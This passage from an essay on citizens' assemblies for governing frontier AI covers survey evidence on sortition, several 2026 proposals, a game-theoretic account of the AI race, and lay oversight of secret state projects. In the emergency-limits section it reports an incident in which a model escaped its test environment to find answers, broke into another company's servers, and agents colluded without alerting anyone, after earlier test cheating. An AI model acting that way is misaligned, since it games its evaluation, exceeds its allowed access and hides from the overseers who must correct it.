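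Future generations cannot take part at all. *how to open representative democracy to the future* discusses proposals for a chamber chosen by lot to make laws for the long term. Such a chamber is appealing because its members would have no election to win in two years' time. However, they would all be alive today and might still care little about the year 2150. A panel could appoint some members or witnesses to argue for future people, but nobody could check whether those people would agree with what was said on their behalf.

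Letting a panel decide for everyone is harder to justify when the harm could be irreversible. Lafont thinks people on the losing side can accept a decision partly because they remain free to reopen the debate and win others over. People who wanted to go ahead can try again next year if a panel decides to wait, but reopening the debate can't undo a catastrophe. A majority therefore needs a stronger justification for accepting an irreversible danger than for postponing a benefit, though delaying a cure can also cause deaths.

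### Would the public accept a panel's decision?

The largest available survey suggests that most Western Europeans are not keen on replacing politicians with panels. *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (Pilet, Bol and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers of about 14,000 people in 15 countries, collected in March and April 2020. Respondents rated the idea of letting randomly selected citizens make decisions instead of politicians on a scale from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good). The average was 4.32. About 18 per cent chose 0, and 6 per cent chose 10.

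Support was higher among people who had less education, found politics too complicated, or had a low opinion of political elites. The people who usually volunteer for panels are broadly the opposite. A lottery could therefore appeal to many citizens who distrust politicians and still fill its seats with people who are already comfortable with politics. Living in a country that had held more assemblies made almost no difference to support.

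Pilet and colleagues also tested whether people support panels only when they expect a decision they favor. They told half of the respondents what share of people in their country held certain opinions on the EU, immigration and social benefits, and then asked whether panels should decide these issues. Among people who got this information, support for panels rose with the share of the population that agreed with them.

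The effect was small for the EU and immigration. Their estimates imply that if the share of compatriots who agree with someone rose from 35 to 65 per cent, her support for a panel would rise by about 0.14 points on the 11-point scale for the EU and 0.26 for immigration. The link was much stronger for social benefits, but it already existed among people who had received no information, and the information weakened it. Pilet and colleagues think those people could guess what others believed. On this evidence, the hope of winning explains part of the support for panels, but probably not most of it.

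People seem to prefer panels that advise to panels that decide. Pilet and colleagues note that earlier research found more support for advisory panels, and Saskia Goldberg's survey experiment, *Just advisory and maximally representative* (2021), also suggests this preference. Pilet and colleagues asked about panels with the power to decide, fearing that respondents would approve of an advisory panel simply because it looked harmless.

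A government that asks for advice and then rejects it may be worse off than if it had never asked. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) tested this with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Respondents read invented newspaper articles about how the Flemish government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly selected citizens had recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without a panel. Respondents then rated the government and its decision on seven-point scales.

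| Compared with a decision made without a panel | Government adopts both measures | Government adopts neither |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| General trust in the government | No significant change | −0.24 |

When the government adopted one of the two measures, ratings were between 0.15 and 0.32 points lower than without a panel. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result cautiously because they had not predicted it, but it matters a good deal because partial adoption is common. They cite OECD figures for 55 mini-publics, in which authorities carried out all the recommendations in about four cases out of ten, some of them in about five out of ten, and none in about one out of ten. If these outcomes affected perceived fairness as they did in the experiment,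 panels would raise it by only about 0.03 to 0.12 points on average. In 39 Spanish cases, authorities carried out all the recommendations in only one case out of ten and some of them in eight out of ten. The same calculation gives an average loss of 0.12 to 0.26 points.

These are rough figures, because real recommendations differ in importance and few people follow what happens to all of them. The respondents were also older, better educated and more often male than the Flemish population. Still, an earlier experiment that Van Dijk and Lefevere describe suggests why ignored advice annoys people. In it, one person divided $20 and always kept $17. Participants who had been allowed to speak before the decision considered it less fair than those who had not.

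Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that people outside a panel support it and its conclusions more when they see its members as "people like them". Lafont points out that respondents in the same research wanted more than ordinary citizens in general; they wanted enough members who shared the trait that mattered for the issue, and they wanted the opposing camp to be present. A panel on AI might therefore need to visibly include both people who fear the technology and people who depend on it before either group would accept a decision that went against them.

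Paulis, who compares six European and four Asian countries, notes that most research on public support for panels comes from Western democracies. In their surveys, Pilet and colleagues and Van Dijk and Lefevere asked people about decisions in their own country or region. Neither team asked whether respondents would accept a foreign panel's decision about a danger that also affected them.

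## What powers over frontier AI have been proposed for citizens' assemblies?

No government has yet given a citizens' assembly power over the development of frontier AI, but several proposals from 2026 would do so. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, a global assembly that would help rival companies and governments trust one another enough to slow down. Other proposals would have lay people write worldwide principles for AI, choose the rules for models that US federal agencies buy, or limit what officials may do in an emergency. Under every proposal, someone other than the assembly would have to enforce its decisions.

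| Proposal | Who runs it | What it decides | What gives it force | Role of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global assembly on the pace of AI | People independent of labs and national governments | How fast frontier AI should advance | Rivals' confidence that the others are slowing too | Evaluators inspect the labs |
| Three-tier global consultation | AI companies at first, the UN at the end | Principles for AI worldwide | Reputation, and access to research and chips | AI models collect and combine people's answers |
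| People's AI Constitution Council | US federal government | Which three sets of rules qualify a model for federal use | Federal contracts | Specialists brief members and test models |
| Assembly for values and review | Left open | Values and emergency limits beforehand, officials' conduct afterwards | Officials' duty to stay within the limits | Specialists diagnose incidents |

### The race as a stag hunt

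In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access to its systems as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours.

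Landemore and Tang explain that this agreement doesn't end the race because American labs are competing with one another and the United States is competing with China. Labs and officials argue that binding regulation would slow America down and let China win, which gives the companies an excuse to keep racing one another.

Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison people often make, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the stag then escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith in the others. The stag here is a slowdown long enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare is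 the lead that one lab or country can gain by racing on.

Some invented numbers show how much trust this requires. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each lab, slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing, and racing is worth 6 whatever the others do. If *q* is the chance that all the others hold back, a lab does better by slowing down only if

10 × q > 6, which means q > 0.6

If a lab has five rivals and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is only 59 per cent (0.9⁵), so the lab races. If inspections raise each rival's chance to 95 per cent, the chance that all five hold back rises to 77 per cent, and the lab slows down even though its goals haven't changed and nobody has forced it to.

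This is why Landemore and Tang want assurance instead of coercion by a world authority. Assurance needs a way for each side to verify what the others are doing, and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators could do the verification, but the labs would hire them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so their reports could not reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. An assembly that represented humanity's diversity and was independent of both labs and governments might be a more credible witness.

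The argument only works if everyone would rather slow down together than win. Landemore and Tang think they would, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. That depends on how likely ruin is. Suppose winning is worth 15 if nothing goes wrong, and a catastrophe costs 75. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, racing is worth

15 × (1 − p) − 75 × p = 15 − 90p

At 10 per cent this comes to 6, as in the first example. At 1 per cent it comes to about 14, more than the 10 from a shared slowdown, so a government that believed the 1 per cent figure would race even if it trusted its rivals completely. Racing and a shared slowdown are equal in value at about 5.6 per cent.

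Influential people disagree about the danger by more than that. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins". A leader who values winning that highly is not in a stag hunt, and trusting China more would not change the decision. An assembly might still persuade such a leader, or the voters, that the danger is larger than they thought, but that is a different task from assuring them that their rivals have slowed down.

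### Would rival governments believe an assembly?

Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Beijing sees evaluations built on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in even a sincere promise of safety without outside verification.

An assembly could partly address the Chinese complaint, since its members would not work for American companies. It could do very little about the American one, because a hundred lay people cannot find out whether a hidden data centre is training a model. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) looks to technical solutions to help rivals cooperate, and without reliable ones an assembly would have no checks to witness. Its members would be more useful judging the evaluators. They could insist on evaluators from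 several countries, question them in public, and report whether any lab had refused them access.

Both governments would also want to know who the members were. A global panel of 100 people chosen in proportion to population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. The US government is unlikely to let such a panel judge American companies, and it could reasonably doubt that the Chinese members were free to say what they thought. Secret ballots and a meeting place in a third country would protect those members a little, but they would still have to return to China.

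Official contact between the United States and China has been slow even without an assembly involved. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI after two years without one, a gap that *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes as remarkable. Neither government is likely to let citizens chosen by lottery decide whether the other has kept its word. An assembly could more plausibly make inspections easier to defend at home, much as Ireland's assembly on abortion gave party leaders a reason to act.

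### What would make a lab comply?

Tang accepts that voluntary pledges are too weak, because rivals that have promised nothing overtake a company that stops first. Lin (2026), in *AI 滅世在即？*, reports that Tang compares the problem with the hole in the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted the chemicals responsible. The comparison is useful because the treaty limited trade with countries that didn't join, which made staying out expensive. But governments negotiated the treaty and their customs officers enforced it. An assembly could recommend a similar treaty on AI, but governments would still have to negotiate and enforce it.

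One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes giving assemblies authority to set binding goals and constraints. To bind an American lab, that authority would have to come from American law. Congress could provide, for example, that a limit proposed by a national assembly takes effect unless both houses vote it down within 60 days. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei has already proposed legislation to slow advanced AI, though safety experts think it would still allow dangerous progress. It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI.

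In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The difficulty is turning that opinion into power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on sortition and deliberation, and recommends studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* adds that real democracy involves a struggle over power and resources. This criticism applies especially to assemblies, because companies' lobbyists keep working after the members have gone home. As in Denmark, much would depend on whether unions, parties or campaign groups took up the recommendations.

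A limit set by an assembly of randomly chosen people would be harder to dismiss as a competitor's trick than a slowdown the companies designed themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one. A rival could easily suspect that Anthropic wanted to protect its lead. Companies are also making judgments that are not theirs alone to make. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Altman's view that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, and objects that nobody elected him to decide this. A lab that expected to lose money from an assembly's limit would probably still oppose it.

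### A global consultation in three tiers

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) called for a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. By August 2026 Landemore feared there might not be time, so in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* she proposes a consultation that starts quickly and becomes more thorough if time allows.

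In the first tier, companies would use their chatbots to ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI that showed where regions disagreed. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators, and correct it. In the third, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Landemore considers the UN the natural convener of the global assembly.

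Parts of this have precedents. In 2022, Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into online discussions about harassment in virtual reality, and in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels sees Engaged California, a state government platform where residents are deliberating about AI and work, as an example of the second tier.

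Landemore herself raises the objections that chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity and that the models summarising their answers aren't neutral. When The Economist compared 25 models with a values survey covering 88 countries, some models were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them rather than discarding them. But those corrections often took more than a century, and a first draft could shape rules for AI long before anyone convened the third tier. The companies would also control the questions, the software and the summary, which would give them even more influence than the organisers of the EU's and Belgium's panels had.

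Making the exercise bigger doesn't solve this. The Carnegie Endowment argues that AI tools could let tens of thousands of people take part while still talking in small groups. That would nearly eliminate the random variation that affects small panels. But even a billion chatbot users would include nobody without internet access, so a properly drawn sample of 1,000 could represent the world better.

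The final text would bind governments and companies only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but campaigners could cite it and violators would damage their reputations. Landemore concedes that many countries that signed the Declaration violate it daily. She expects those who refuse to take part to also lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. Losing access to chips would hurt a European government much more than the United States, whose companies design the most advanced ones. Taiwan and the Netherlands have leverage because their companies make those chips and the machines that produce them, but both rely on American protection.

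Connected by Data, which organised Britain's People's Panel on AI, has worked on a more modest route through the UN. In September 2024 it and the ISWE Foundation published an options paper with five designs for including citizens' deliberation in global AI governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *Global Citizens Assembly on AI*. It is now the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation central to international AI governance. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

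The UN General Assembly created that Dialogue and an independent scientific panel in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Citizens would have an official meeting to report to and a group of scientists to question. But the Dialogue is meant to build agreement between countries, so a lab could ignore its conclusions as easily as a citizens' report.

### Choosing the rules for models the government buys

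*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier 2026) gives the most specific proposal for enforcement. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, serving two-year terms, would choose three "constitutions", documents like Anthropic's that guide how a model behaves. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

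Members would first spend three months learning about AI from materials prepared by government and industry experts. They would then choose from constitutions submitted by labs, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would analyse the submissions and check how models trained on them behaved. CAISI could recall the Council to consider amendments if AI advanced so far that a constitution no longer worked.

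No lab would have to comply, but Frazier expects few to give up federal business and thinks large firms and other buyers would come to prefer the same standard. This incentive is real and requires no treaty, but it has gaps. If one of the three constitutions were much laxer than the others, every lab could choose it. A lab could train a compliant model for the government and sell a different one to everyone else. Defence and intelligence agencies might demand exemptions if a rival's non-compliant model were better.

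The Council's power would also cover only part of the danger. A constitution guides a model's behaviour, but doesn't limit how capable the model may be or set how well a company must protect it from theft. Criminals who stole a well-behaved model could retrain it to help them. The Council could therefore influence what an AI system refuses to do without deciding how much catastrophic risk the country accepts.

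### Limits before an emergency and review after it

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), a forum post, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values, because these decisions need careful thought and are rarely urgent. It considers them badly suited to investigating technical incidents, which requires speed and specialised knowledge. Explaining the details of an incident to a large group could also spread dangerous information.

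Emergencies fall in between, since officials have to act fast but shouldn't have unlimited power. Under the proposal, an assembly would set the limits beforehand. It might decide, for instance, that officials can suspend a model for up to 14 days if two independent teams find that it has attacked outside computers, and that only parliament can extend the suspension. Afterwards, an assembly would review whether the officials had respected the limits.

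An incident from July 2026 shows how lay review could work. Tang describes how a model that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment to look for the answers and broke into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of AI agents colluded, and none tried to alert a human. Only engineers could reconstruct the incident, but the report on it acknowledged that models had cheated before, and lay reviewers could have asked why nobody had tightened the tests after the earlier cheating.

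The earlier cheating came to light only after an outside company suffered harm, so a review panel would depend on a legal duty to report such events. Limits written in advance may also fit poorly with what actually happens. A rule about attacks on outside computers leaves officials unsure whether it applies when a model persuades an employee to do the damage. Officials would need some freedom to interpret the rule, and the assembly would need to meet again soon enough to judge whether they had interpreted it fairly. Despite these weaknesses, this is the most realistic division of labour available, because it asks lay people for judgments they can make and gives officials instructions they can follow.

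### Speed, secrets, lobbying and borders

An obvious practical objection is that citizens' assemblies are slow, taking about 11 months on average. A standing panel that set general principles would not have to start afresh for each model, but it would also matter whether labs could release models while the panel deliberated. If they could, they would benefit from any delay. Requiring them to wait for approval would give them a reason to hand over evidence promptly, though the delay could harm patients waiting for a medical discovery.

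Some evidence would be too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. In American trials that involve classified evidence, jurors don't need a security clearance, and judges can instruct them not to disclose what they heard. A panel on AI would seldom need the most hazardous details. Its members would have to know, for example, that a model raised amateurs' chance of completing one stage of making a weapon from 20 to 50 per cent, but not how that stage works. The panel could choose specialists to inspect the rest.

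Members chosen by lot have no campaign donors to please, as Claudia Chwalisz points out in Denizen's *Citizen's Assemblies with Claudia Chwalisz*, but nobody has had much reason to bribe a panel whose advice a government could ignore. If a vote could delay a product worth billions, and the panel was split 60 to 40 in favour of delay, a company would need only 11 members to switch sides. Secret ballots would help, since a briber could not check that a member had voted as agreed, and so would banning members from working for AI companies for some years afterwards. Organisers would also have to decide whether members could prepare by asking a chatbot made by the company they were judging.

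A national assembly could get its decisions into law, but it would leave out most of the people at risk. A global assembly could include them but would have no police or courts to enforce its decisions. One compromise is to hold national assemblies at the same time, with the same question and evidence, and compare the results. If most of them wanted similar limits, diplomats would have a starting point for a treaty. If they disagreed, the comparison would show differences that a single global vote would have hidden. In countries whose governments don't allow free debate, though, nobody could tell whether an assembly had reported what its members really thought.

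### Could a lay panel check a state-run AI project?

All these proposals assume that companies build frontier AI and that governments could restrain them. A government might instead build it in secret, as the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, when only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for. If officials hid such a project from parliament and the voters, could a lay panel take over some of the supervision?

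The first difficulty is who would appoint the panel, since one chosen by the project's leaders would be worthless as a check on them. Parliament could create the panel by law when it first approved the project's funding, and have a court or an electoral commission run the lottery to select members. Once the project had escaped parliament's control, it would probably be too late, because nobody with the authority to create the panel would know enough to demand one.

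It would be harder to inform a panel about a secret project than about a private lab. Outsiders can test a company's released models, and competitors and journalists look for its mistakes. A secret project has no public product to test and no competitors to point out its mistakes. The panel would need the right to question any employee, read internal reports, hire its own specialists and protect people who spoke up.

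Security vetting could also change who sits on the panel. Suppose half the volunteers are sceptical of the project, and the vetting officers reject 60 per cent of the sceptics but only 20 per cent of the others. The sceptics' share of the pool falls from a half to a third, even if the lottery then held among those who remain is fair. A judge could hear appeals, and the panel could publish how many people the officers had rejected. Letting members serve without clearance, as jurors do, would avoid the problem, but a government that wanted secrecy above all would resist it.

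The panel would depend on officials to enforce its decisions. Its position would be stronger if the project's funding ran out every six months unless the panel renewed it, because the project's leaders could not then ignore an unwelcome report. But treasury officials would still have to stop the payments, and judges would have to back them. Similarly, a criminal jury can free a defendant whom the government wants in prison only because guards follow the court's orders. If the project's leaders could order officials to keep paying, the panel would have only its right to speak, which would at least let it announce that the project had refused to answer its questions, without revealing any secrets.

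A successful project might also make the government less dependent on officials' cooperation. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* discusses Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's argument that once AI can replace human workers, powerful actors will lose their incentive to invest in people, much as oil revenue lets some rulers ignore their citizens. A government that could run its offices with AI would have less to fear from civil servants who refused an order. A lay panel could therefore add to the supervision of a state project that still answers to courts and parliament, but it could not replace them. It would have most influence early on, while the project still depended on people who could refuse to cooperate.
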